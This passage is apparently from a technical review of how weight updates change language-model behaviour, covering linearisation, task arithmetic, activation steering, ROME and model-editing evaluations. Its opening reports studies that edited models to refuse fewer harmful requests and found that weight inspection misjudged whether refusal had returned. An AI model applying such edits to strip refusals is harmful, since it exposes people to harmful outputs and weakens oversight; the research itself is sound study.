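Experiments on language models give direct evidence of a looser kind of redundancy, in which different weights produce a similar rate of some behaviour. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and a separate one made their answers shorter. The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on fixed example answers (ordinary supervised fine-tuning) and checked both the behaviour and the weights.

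They used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of questions and answers, and did not choose them to counteract either edit. About one in a thousand was a refusal. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused and the average length, in tokens, of its answers to 300 other questions.

| Model | Refusals: original | Edited | Fine-tuned | Length: original | Edited | Fine-tuned |
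|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 |

The edit lowered the average refusal rate from 0.90 to 0.06, and fine-tuning raised it to 0.61. Yet fine-tuning hardly reversed the edit itself. It restored only about 0.4% of what the edits had changed in the weights, averaged over all the runs, and about 1% in the runs where refusal came back. Fine-tuning changed the edited part of the weights more than it changed randomly chosen directions, but almost at right angles to the change that would have undone the edit.

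The results for brevity were mixed. Three models still gave short answers after fine-tuning, and two of them answered even more briefly than before. SOLAR's answers returned to their original length and Qwen's returned most of the way, though Qwen's were so short to begin with that the difference was only about ten tokens.

Glass and colleagues also trained edited copies with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a second model to score the answers. Both edits kept nearly all of their effect, with an average refusal rate of 0.07 and an average answer length of 59.4 tokens. These runs used different data, fewer steps and a learning rate ten times lower, so Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods directly. They think the outcome depends on how strongly the training works against the edited behaviour, but they did not test this by varying the share of refusals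 in the data.

Only SOLAR returned to its full original refusal rate, so the original and fine-tuned versions of the other four models behave alike only in part. The measurements cover only the kinds of matrix that contained the edits, and would not detect a reversal that worked through a combination of changes elsewhere. Glass and colleagues did not find out how refusal came back, and it may depend on mechanisms that were in the models all along. Researchers have also found several circuits for one behaviour within a single model. Still, somebody who inspected the fine-tuned weights would have found the edit almost intact, and would have been wrong to infer that the models still complied with harmful requests.

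### What a shared base model fixes

One objection is that exact symmetries are mostly a bookkeeping problem, which a shared starting point avoids and a standard form can fix. People who study updates usually compare fine-tuned copies of one base model rather than unrelated models, and those copies start with their units in the same order and their matrices on the same scale. In the two-weight example, every copy would start at (2, 3), so adding 1 to w₁ would always give 9x.

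The reply is largely right about exact symmetries, and matching helps even when networks were trained separately. When Lim and colleagues averaged the weights of pairs of wide image classifiers, the loss was 2.64 higher than that of the originals. Reordering the units of one network to match the other before averaging cut the increase to 0.51. For narrower networks, reordering cut it only from 3.29 to 2.04, so it does not always remove most of the increase. Zhang and colleagues also got better merged transformers by rotating the attention matrices to align them before averaging.

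Lim and colleagues also trained programs to predict a classifier's accuracy from its weights. A simple program explained 33% of the variation in accuracy for ordinary networks and 59% for networks designed to have fewer symmetries. But the best program, which is designed to ignore the order of the units, explained about 98% for both kinds. A well-designed program can evidently handle symmetries, at least when predicting a single number.

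A shared base model doesn't remove the redundancy that comes from flat directions. Two updates to the same base that differ only along a flat direction behave alike on every input in the dataset, but their products BA are different matrices, and any standard form will represent them differently. It may be possible to find the flat directions once for the base model and ignore them in its descendants. Lanzillotta and Hofmann report, from preliminary experiments, that networks with a common early history share a large part of their flat directions. Even then, ignoring these directions would be safe only for inputs like the ones used to find them.

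The reply is harder to apply to the models of Glass and colleagues. Each original model shared a starting point with its edited and fine-tuned versions, so mismatched units or scales are unlikely to explain how refusal returned without a reversal of the edit. To handle such cases, a reader of weight updates would have to recognise that quite different changes can have similar effects, and that an edit can remain in the weights after its effect has mostly gone.

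Having many solutions helps a developer who is designing a weight update, because any of them will produce the desired behaviour. But solutions that behave the same now may respond differently to the next round of training, and testing their present behaviour can't guarantee how.

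## When the effects of weight changes add up, and when they interact

The two-weight network of the last section responded to the same update differently from different starting points, but anyone who knew the starting weights could work out the result. The simplest way to try the same calculation on a language model is to assume that the update is small enough for every output to respond in a straight line. With θ₀ for the base model's weights and Δ for the update, the assumption is

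f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + J·Δ

J, the Jacobian, is a table of sensitivities with a row for each output and a column for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which that output changes as that weight changes, starting from the base model. The full table would be enormous, but a program can compute the product J·Δ for one prompt with about as much computation as running the model a few times.

If this approximation were exact, doubling an update would double its effect, and two updates together would have the sum of their separate effects. Predicting how an update changes the model's output on a prompt would take one multiplication. Finding an update that changes the output in a chosen way on certain prompts, and leaves it unchanged on the rest, would mean solving a set of linear equations.

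The function f = w₁w₂ equals 6 when w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. Its sensitivity is 3 to w₁ and 2 to w₂, so adding 1 to w₁ alone raises f by 3, and adding 1 to w₂ alone raises it by 2. The linear estimate for adding 1 to both is therefore a rise of 5, but f becomes 3 × 4 = 12, a rise of 6. The extra 1 is the cross term, the product of the two changes, which appears only when both weights change. With steps of 0.1, f becomes 2.1 × 3.1 = 6.51, a rise of 0.51 against an estimate of 0.50. Making the steps ten times smaller makes the linear part ten times smaller and the cross term a hundred times smaller, so the linear estimate is good if the update is small enough. Experiments are needed to determine whether real fine-tuning updates are that small.

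### Where cross terms come from

Each transformer layer works on what earlier layers have added, so the model in effect multiplies the weights of different layers together. Changing both an early matrix and a later one therefore has an effect beyond the sum of their separate effects. In a model with dozens of blocks, there are also effects that depend on the product of three, four or more changes. In the small image networks that Lanzillotta and Hofmann studied, interactions between layers made up most of the nonlinear response.

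Attention adds cross terms within a single layer because it multiplies queries by keys. Suppose a query and a key are both (1, 0), so their dot product is 1. Changing either one alone to (1, 3) leaves the product at 1, but changing both raises it to 10. Testing each change separately would not reveal this effect.

The two-line description of a block left out normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before a layer uses it. Suppose the stream is (1, 0) and each of two updates adds 1 to the second number. With one update the stream is (1, 1), and dividing by its length makes the second number 0.71. With both updates it is (1, 2), and the second number becomes 0.89, less than the 1.41 you would get by adding the separate effects.

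### Fine-tuning as a linear problem

The linear approximation can also describe training. Suppose a model takes one small training step on an example x′. To first order, its output for another input x changes in proportion to

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

where ∇f(x) is the row of sensitivities for x. This quantity is the neural tangent kernel, and it is large when the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. Applied to Terry's experiment, it would estimate how far one step on a sports question moves the answer to a question about guns. (Some methods for tracing behaviour back to training data compare gradients in a similar way.)

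If the sensitivities stayed constant during training, so would the kernel, and one could calculate the outcome of fine-tuning from the base model and the data without training anything. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the kernel does stay constant in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In the two-weight example, however, the kernel is the sum w₁² + w₂² from the last section, which changes with the weights. Increasing each weight by 1 raises the sum from 13 to 25, so the same training error then changes the output almost twice as fast.

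Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, try to keep training within the range where the linear picture is accurate. They add a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that training minimises

training error + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that after training for a time t, the weights have moved by at most

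‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ C·(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

C depends on the model's initial error and on how sensitive its outputs are to its weights. With the penalty, the distance cannot exceed C/λ. Without it, the bound is C·t, which grows throughout training. A second bound limits the difference between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation. This bound grows roughly in proportion to t even with the penalty, so it guarantees little after a long run.

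To test this, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, for two tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a review is positive (SST-2). In the table, "moved" is the distance between the weights before and after training, and "gap" is the difference between the model's outputs and the linear approximation's.

| λ | CoLA: moved | Gap | Accuracy | SST-2: moved | Gap | Accuracy |
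|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A moderate penalty reduced accuracy only slightly and kept the weights much closer to the base model, but it improved the linear approximation less. On SST-2, raising λ from 0 to 10 cut the distance by 87% but the gap by only 17%. A weak penalty of 0.1 made the gap larger than no penalty did, though the weights moved less. The size of an update is therefore only a rough guide to whether its effects will be linear. The proofs do not cover ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such penalty. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that a 2023 study by Malladi and colleagues found linear behaviour in some fine-tuning runs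 but not in others.

They also used the kernel to make predictions before training, by computing its condition number from 32 training examples. This is roughly the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates at which a linear model would learn different patterns in the data. With adapters on the queries and values of the first and last layers, the condition number was 9,490 for CoLA, 6,413 for SST-2, 5,899 for the IMDb film reviews and 4,167 for Yelp reviews. The loss on held-out examples after training followed the same order, from 0.529 for CoLA down to 0.260 for Yelp. For a different set of matrices, computing the kernel on Yelp took about four minutes, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours.

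The experiment covered only four datasets, which differ in many ways besides their kernels. The number was also much less useful for choosing which layers to train on a given dataset. On IMDb, it rose from 179 to 5,899 when the last layer was trained along with the first, but accuracy went from 89.56% to 89.50%. The test also covered only how well the model would learn its training task. A kernel could in principle predict side effects on unrelated prompts, but the experiment did not test this.

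### Adding one update to another

Developers have a practical reason to hope that effects add up, since they could then combine skills without further training. Ilharco and colleagues proposed this in 2022 under the name task arithmetic. One fine-tunes copies of a base model on separate tasks, takes the update τ from each, and builds

θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + …

where each α sets the strength of one update. Subtracting an update is supposed to remove a skill.

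*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) tests this on eight image-recognition tasks with CLIP ViT-B/32, an image model. The base model averaged 48.4%, and eight separately fine-tuned models averaged 90.9%. A single model with all eight updates at full strength scored 32.0%, which is below the base model. Weakening all the updates by the same factor, chosen to give the best score, raised the result to 73.5%.

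They then replaced the network with its linear approximation, both for training and for use, so that the effects of updates added exactly. At full strength the sum scored 76.7%, far better than 32.0% but still 14 points below the separate models. Some of the shortfall may come from the linear approximation being a weaker model to begin with. The rest illustrates a problem that additivity cannot solve. An update for one task can change the outputs on another task's images, and the sum will include any such unwanted changes.

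In 2023, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues named the missing property weight disentanglement. Updates are disentangled if each one changes the model's outputs only on inputs from its own task. Terry's southern update would fail this condition because it also affects political answers.

In a linear model the condition is easy to state. Adding an update τ changes the output for an input x by J(x)τ, so this product should be close to zero for every x that belongs to another task. Porrello and colleagues penalise its average squared size during training:

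average of ‖J(x)τ‖² = τᵀGτ, where G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)

The matrix G summarises how the outputs on the other task's data depend on the weights, so developers can share it and keep the data private. The number of entries in G is the square of the number of weights, so they approximate it one layer at a time, using two small matrices for each. With this penalty, the eight updates together scored 85.8% at full strength. The penalty also improved subtraction. When developers subtracted updates while keeping at least 95% of the base model's accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, accuracy on the tasks being removed fell to 3.4%, compared with 20.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

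The penalty protects only the kinds of input used to compute G. Terry could have included political questions, but would first have had to suspect that sports training might affect the model's answers to them.

The advantage of linearisation was also smaller for text. On six language tasks with T5-base, a small language model, separately trained models averaged 85.9%. At the best strength, the sum of ordinary updates scored 75.7%, the linearised sum 76.9% and the penalised version 78.7%.

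Updates for writing styles seem to combine more easily in chat models. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, trained LoRA adapters that made three models, the largest with about seven billion weights, answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language. They chose these styles because the styles are independent of each other. When they added the adapters singly, in pairs and all together, a classifier detected each requested style in 78.2% of the answers on average. This average includes single adapters, so we can't tell from it how much combining them reduced the rate.

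They also trained cross terms, which are extra matrices that take effect only when two or three of the styles are active together. These raised the average only from 78.2% to 79.9%, so either the three styles interacted little or the extra matrices captured little of the interaction. In another variant, they deleted 90% of each adapter's numbers at random before adding the adapters, and the score was still 78.5%. Most of the individual numbers in these updates were evidently unnecessary, so interpreting them one by one could be misleading.

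### Replacing an update with a shift in activations

An update would be easier to interpret if it amounted to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream. Researchers often add such vectors on purpose, a technique called activation steering. For a single matrix, part of the equivalence is exact:

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

Adding an update ΔW to a weight matrix adds the vector ΔWx to the matrix's output, where x is the matrix's input. This vector depends on x, so it generally differs from one prompt to the next, and later layers transform it.

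Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, work out how far the equivalence extends in the gated MLP layers that most recent models use. Such a layer computes

MLP(h) = W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. To first order, a small change to W_g or W_u has an effect of the same form as a small shift in the input h. A change to W_d adds a term that no shift of that form contains, so they move the shift to a point after the layer. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the size of the update. One of the neglected terms is the product of the changes to W_g and W_u, whose outputs the layer multiplies together.

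They favour placing the shift at the end of the whole block, where it can also stand in for changes to attention. They prove how closely a linear shift there can copy a linear shift to the MLP's output alone. The relative error is

p₁ sin²a₁ + p₂ sin²a₂ + …

where the p's add up to one. The angles a₁, a₂ and so on measure how differently the two places arrange the examples relative to each other. If the arrangements match, the error is zero. This result compares two places to put a shift, and it does not limit the error from replacing a finished weight update with a shift.

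In tests on four models with one to eight billion weights, small trainable shifts after every block came within 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning, averaged over six benchmarks. They required training at most 0.04% as many numbers. These shifts could vary with the input, and a version that added the same vector for every input fell short by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average. Adila and colleagues trained the shifts on the task data rather than deriving them from the fine-tuned weights, so the results show that shifts can reach similar scores, not that they reproduce what a particular update does. The researchers warn that the equivalence is local and may fail when changes are large.

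Kunda and colleagues do start from existing updates. They treat a layer's activations h as a function of the strengths s₁, s₂ and so on of several adapters, calculate how fast h changes as each strength rises from zero, and use that rate of change as the adapter's steering vector. Taylor's theorem bounds the error:

‖error‖ ≤ ½ M‖s‖²

M is a bound on the curvature, which is how quickly the rates of change vary between zero and the chosen strengths. Averaging over many prompts gives a single vector for every prompt, but adds a second error. The bound on that error depends on how widely the activations vary across prompts and how strongly the vector depends on them. Both bounds are small only if the curvature is small, which isn't guaranteed at full strength.

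Steering one layer with these vectors produced the requested styles 42.6% of the time. Training the cross terms to reduce curvature raised this to 46.4%. The best competing steering method reached 30.3%. The advantage ranged from 39 percentage points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 0.7 on Gemma-4-E2B. Adding the adapters themselves worked 78.2% of the time, but those adapters changed every layer, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the linear approximation. The difference was especially large for analogies, where steering worked 20.2% of the time and adding the adapters worked 74.2% of the time.

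### Does a behaviour have a stable direction in the weights?

Even where effects add up, a rule for reading or writing updates would be of little use if the same training changed the weights in a different direction each time. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. They trained LoRA adapters on about 340 short replies to everyday events, such as a late bus. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and each adapter's set expressed one of six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the positive opposites of these.

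Across ten models, training made models choose their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on questionnaire items of kinds absent from the training data. Models trained on the "incapable" replies were also about three to six times as likely as those trained on the "capable" replies to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that both could answer correctly.

For four models, Wu and colleagues repeated the training with different seeds, numbers that fix the random choices in a training run. In three of these models, they split each update into a part common to all six beliefs, a part that separates negative from positive beliefs, and a remainder specific to one belief. They estimated these parts from two seeds and subtracted the belief-specific part from the update produced with a third seed.

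If that part pointed the same way on every seed, subtracting it should have left the model unable to tell its trained belief from the other two of the same sign. The table shows how often a model chose its trained belief among choices of the right sign, where chance is 33.3%.

| Model | Full update | Its own belief's part removed | Another belief's part removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.1% | 44.8% | 49.9% |
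| Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49.8% | 46.5% | 49.6% |

Removing the part for the trained belief had a larger effect than removing the part for another belief, so the seeds do share something specific to each belief. But removing the trained belief's part eliminated only about 35% of the excess over chance in Llama, 41% in Qwen and 20% in Gemma. These percentages are rough, because the 95% intervals before and after removal overlap in all three models. What remained of the third seed's update still favoured the trained belief.

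The behaviour was much more consistent. In Llama, training with three different seeds shifted choices towards the trained belief by 23.3, 22.2 and 20.6 points. The changes in activations were also consistent, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98 between two seeds, where 1 means the same direction. This comparison was somewhat less strict than the test on weights, because it included whatever activation changes all six beliefs had in common, while the test on weights isolated the part specific to one belief.

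One possible explanation is the random initialization of LoRA adapters. B starts at zero and A starts with random values, so early training can change each weight matrix only in ways that A allows, and A differs between seeds. Different updates could then produce similar activations. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Full fine-tuning has no such random matrix, so it might give more consistent directions.

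Someone with a belief's direction learned from two training runs could remove only part of that belief from a third run by subtracting the direction, even though all the seeds shared a base model, training data and settings.

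## What model editing shows about location, success and side effects

A model's belief about itself can affect almost any of its answers, so it is hard to check whether an update has changed only that belief. Edits to single facts are easier to test. A researcher can pick one fact, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, calculate a weight change that should replace the model's answer, and then question the model about that fact and others.

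### Tracing a fact through the model

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a way to look for where a model recalls a fact, and ROME, a way to change that fact. Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT models complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researcher records every activation.
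2. In the noised run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. In an example from Hase and colleagues, its probability dropped from 92.3% to 0.1%.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the noised run but overwrites one vector, at one token and one layer, with its copy from the clean run. The later layers then continue from there.

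The tracing effect of that vector is the probability that it brings back:

tracing effect = P(Seattle, one vector restored) − P(Seattle, noised)

Repeating the third run for each token and layer produces a map of where the clean information is enough to recover the answer. Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the output of MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention layers.

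"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve stored facts about the subject of a prompt, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

ROME, short for rank-one model editing, uses this picture to make the model answer "Paris". Let k be the vector of hidden-unit values inside an MLP layer, and W the layer's second matrix, which turns k into the output Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is a key and Wk is the value stored under it. (These are not the keys and values of attention.)

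A matrix can indeed work this way. If k₁ and k₂ are perpendicular and have length one, then W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ returns v₁ for k₁ and v₂ for k₂. Real keys overlap, so a real matrix can match its stored values only approximately. To add a new pair, k\* and v\*, Meng and colleagues look for the matrix that returns exactly v\* for k\* and otherwise disturbs the stored pairs as little as possible, measured by squared error. The solution is

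W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

- k\* is the key for the subject. To find it, they run the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts, read the hidden-unit values at the last subject token, and average them.
- v\* is the value for the new fact. An optimiser searches for a vector that makes "Paris" likely when it replaces the MLP layer's output at that token. A second term penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", measured by KL divergence (how far one set of output probabilities is from another), so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
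- C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys that the model produces on ordinary text, in this case a sample of Wikipedia. It records which directions keys often use.
- Λ is the column vector (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*), which is the difference between the wanted and the old output, divided by a number that sets the scale.

Multiplying W′ by k\* confirms that the edit works:

W′k\* = Wk\* + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*

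The same algebra gives the effect on any other key k:

W′k − Wk = s·(v\* − Wk\*), where s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

So every key receives the same change in output, multiplied by a number s that depends on how much the key overlaps with k\*. Suppose k\* is (1, 1), and another fact has the key (1, 0). Without C, s would be 1/2, and the other fact would receive half the change. If ordinary text uses the first direction heavily, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1) and s drops to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Including C therefore makes the edit depend less on directions that many other keys share.

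The side effects of a ROME edit within the edited matrix are known exactly before anyone runs the changed model, but the effects of the matrix's altered output on later layers are not.

Editing one fact about a subject can also change others. In these models a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the key at "Needle" is the same whether the prompt continues "is in downtown" or "was designed by", and both prompts receive the full change v\* − Wk\*. Whether the second answer stays intact depends entirely on v\*, and the optimiser that chooses v\* preserves only the general description "Space Needle is a".

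Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false facts for editing experiments. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one for all the edited prompts and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects whose correct answer was the old one, the correct answer was more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also succeeded on every edited prompt, but it reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%. In one example, the edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After ROME made this edit, the model still described Robert Millikan as a physicist, but after three other editing methods made it, the model described him as a biologist or medical scientist.

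The edits work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's city does not change the model's answer when a prompt asks for Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer requires a second edit.

When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different tokens and layers, it worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, roughly where tracing effects were largest. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. But they compared averages over many facts, and they also conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing a particular fact should help little in choosing which layer to edit.

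### Whether a trace predicts a successful edit

Hase and colleagues tested this separately for each fact. They used GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that the model already completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time. They then made a separate ROME edit at each of nine layers and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved, so a perfect edit scores 1.

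At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. If edits worked best where the model stores the fact, these correlations should have been positive. Tracing also located many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range people normally edit, but edits within that range still succeeded.

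Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained, using R², which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). R² was 0.947 for the choice of layer alone, 0.016 for the tracing effect alone, and 0.948 for both together, so the tracing effect explained almost nothing beyond what the choice of layer already did.

Much of the 0.947 probably reflects the contrast between the last layer and the rest, because edits scored above 96% on average at every other layer tested. Most edits also scored close to perfect, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But near-perfect scores on one measure are unlikely to fully explain the lack of a relation between tracing results and edit success, because Hase and colleagues found the same result when they scored paraphrases or similar subjects instead, and when they used GPT-2 XL, another dataset or another method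 of locating facts.

Tracing might be relevant to a different kind of edit, so besides inserting a false answer, they also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, and training the model to give the answer it had given in the noised run. Finally, in a variant called Fact Forcing, they added noise to the subject and trained the model to give the correct answer anyway, which closely imitates what tracing does. A clear relation appeared only in this variant, when they used fine-tuning to make the edit. The tracing effect explained about 3% more of the variation than the layer alone, compared with 1.5% in the other experiments. The relation was statistically significant but too weak to be useful for choosing a layer, even in this task, which was the most like tracing.

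These results support Hase and colleagues' explanation that tracing and editing are used to answer different questions. Location still matters. ROME works better on average at the last subject token, which tracing had highlighted, than at other tokens, and the large R² for the layer shows that some layers are worse to edit than others. But tracing a particular fact did not help to choose which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues studied only short factual prompts and two models, neither larger than GPT-J.

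### Replies and newer tests

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, but argue that a better way of locating facts does help. They suggest that methods that look only at the output tend to find the parts of the model that turn a fact into an answer in a certain format. Editing those parts might hide the fact while leaving it in the model. They instead looked for the earlier layers where the model first retrieves the fact.

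The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sports of a set of 1,567 athletes from the model's activations after each layer. They inferred that the model was looking up the sport in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only the MLP layers in that range to make the model associate 16 or 64 of the athletes with different sports. They compared the result with fine-tuning the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing, and with fine-tuning all the weights. They repeated the experiment in three models with seven to nine billion weights each.

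The difference appeared when the model answered the same questions in multiple-choice form. Edits to the lookup layers beat all the others by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new sport. Editing the parts chosen by tracing did no better than editing the whole model, and sometimes did worse.

Further training can bring an old behaviour back, as it did with the refusals in Glass and colleagues' models. To test for this, Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the lost knowledge after edits guided by tracing and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. The edits guided by tracing may have been easier to reverse because they left the original sport in the early layers, where probes could still decode it almost perfectly.

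These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, whose main score measured whether the model gave the new answer to the original prompt. Editing any of many layers may be enough for that, while far fewer layers may work for changing the answer in every format. But when Guo and colleagues changed the answer for every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of layer did about equally well. They also had to find the lookup layers by hand, and they needed a different procedure for CounterFact because its answers do not fall into a few categories that a probe could learn.

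Newer work on tracing is mixed. Two results concern its stability and its relation to the best layers for editing:

- *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's city to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. With two wordings of the Space Needle fact, the layer moved from 18 to 14. These are only a few examples, but an editor who relied on a single trace could pick quite different layers for the same fact.
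- *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing effects and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, and 0.33 in the other, Dream. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both, so the low figure for Dream did not come from a quirk of causal tracing. Edits simply kept working in layers where the traces had faded.

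The 0.98 doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it comes from comparing layers with each other, as Meng and colleagues did, and not from comparing facts at a given layer. But the same comparison gave very different results in two models of the same broad type, so anyone editing a model would have to test that model before trusting its traces.

Tracing may also be more useful for knowledge that takes several forms. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced formulas and verbal descriptions of rules in GPT-J to layers 2 to 4, and particular instances of the rules to layers 13 to 15, so its method edits the two groups of layers separately. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found a small benefit from choosing layers carefully in a model that handles images and text.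 Success on the edited fact was 94.77% with the last three layers, 95.22% with traced layers and 96.00% with layers chosen separately for each input. On a fine-grained test of generalisation, the scores were 70.90, 75.01 and 76.25.

All these studies infer where a fact is stored, then judge the inference by how useful it is. *LACUNA* tests locating methods more strictly by choosing which individual weights will store certain facts before the model is trained on them. Researchers can then check a method's answer against the known weights, whether or not an edit succeeds.

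### How well edits work outside the usual tests

The success rates close to 100% also depend on how researchers test edited models. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editing to correct models' mistakes. They collected 19,249 questions from three public question-answering datasets, found the ones that each model got wrong, edited in the right answers and asked again. Llama-2-7b-chat then answered an average of 38.5% of these questions correctly across six editing methods, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

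Two features of the usual tests account for most of the difference. The first is teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model predicts the next one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model is given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it predicts "Röntgen", even if it would have got the first name wrong. The second is that testers cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any text the model would generate afterwards. One edited model, asked for the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics, repeated Röntgen's name many times. Another correctly answered "April 1st" and then added a false statement about April 2nd.

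Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the cut-off separately on Llama-3-8B. After ROME edits, a second language model judged 95.4% of the answers correct when they were cut off at the right length, but only 47.8% when the edited model generated text until it stopped on its own. With task instructions in the prompt, the figures were 78.3% and 55.6%. Many of the edits that failed without the cut-off had changed the fact as intended, but the model didn't produce a usable answer. Hase and colleagues' score depends on the probability of the new answer, so it would not detect such failures.

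The results become much worse when edits accumulate. The table shows percentages for Llama-2-7b-chat. For the last two columns, Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another before testing.

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100.0 | 61.1 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
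| MEND (a trained network proposes the edit) | 94.2 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT (ROME extended to many facts) | 92.9 | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GRACE (adds a memory) | 98.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| WISE (adds a memory) | 99.8 | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 |

No method in the table both learned the new facts and preserved the old ones. GRACE kept every unrelated answer but rarely produced the new facts. Fine-tuning retained about half of the edits but lost almost all the unrelated answers.

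ROME collapsed even though a single ROME edit did little damage to unrelated answers. The equation for W′ keeps the disturbance from each edit small, but the disturbances from a thousand edits can still add up. Yang and colleagues saw this happen gradually with MEMIT. They edited 100 facts in five batches of 20 and retested the earlier batches after each new one. Success on the first batch started high and fell steeply as they made more edits. MEMIT did best when it received all the facts in one batch and could compute a single update for them, but no method scored above 30% on Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits, whatever the batch size.

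### Effects on related facts

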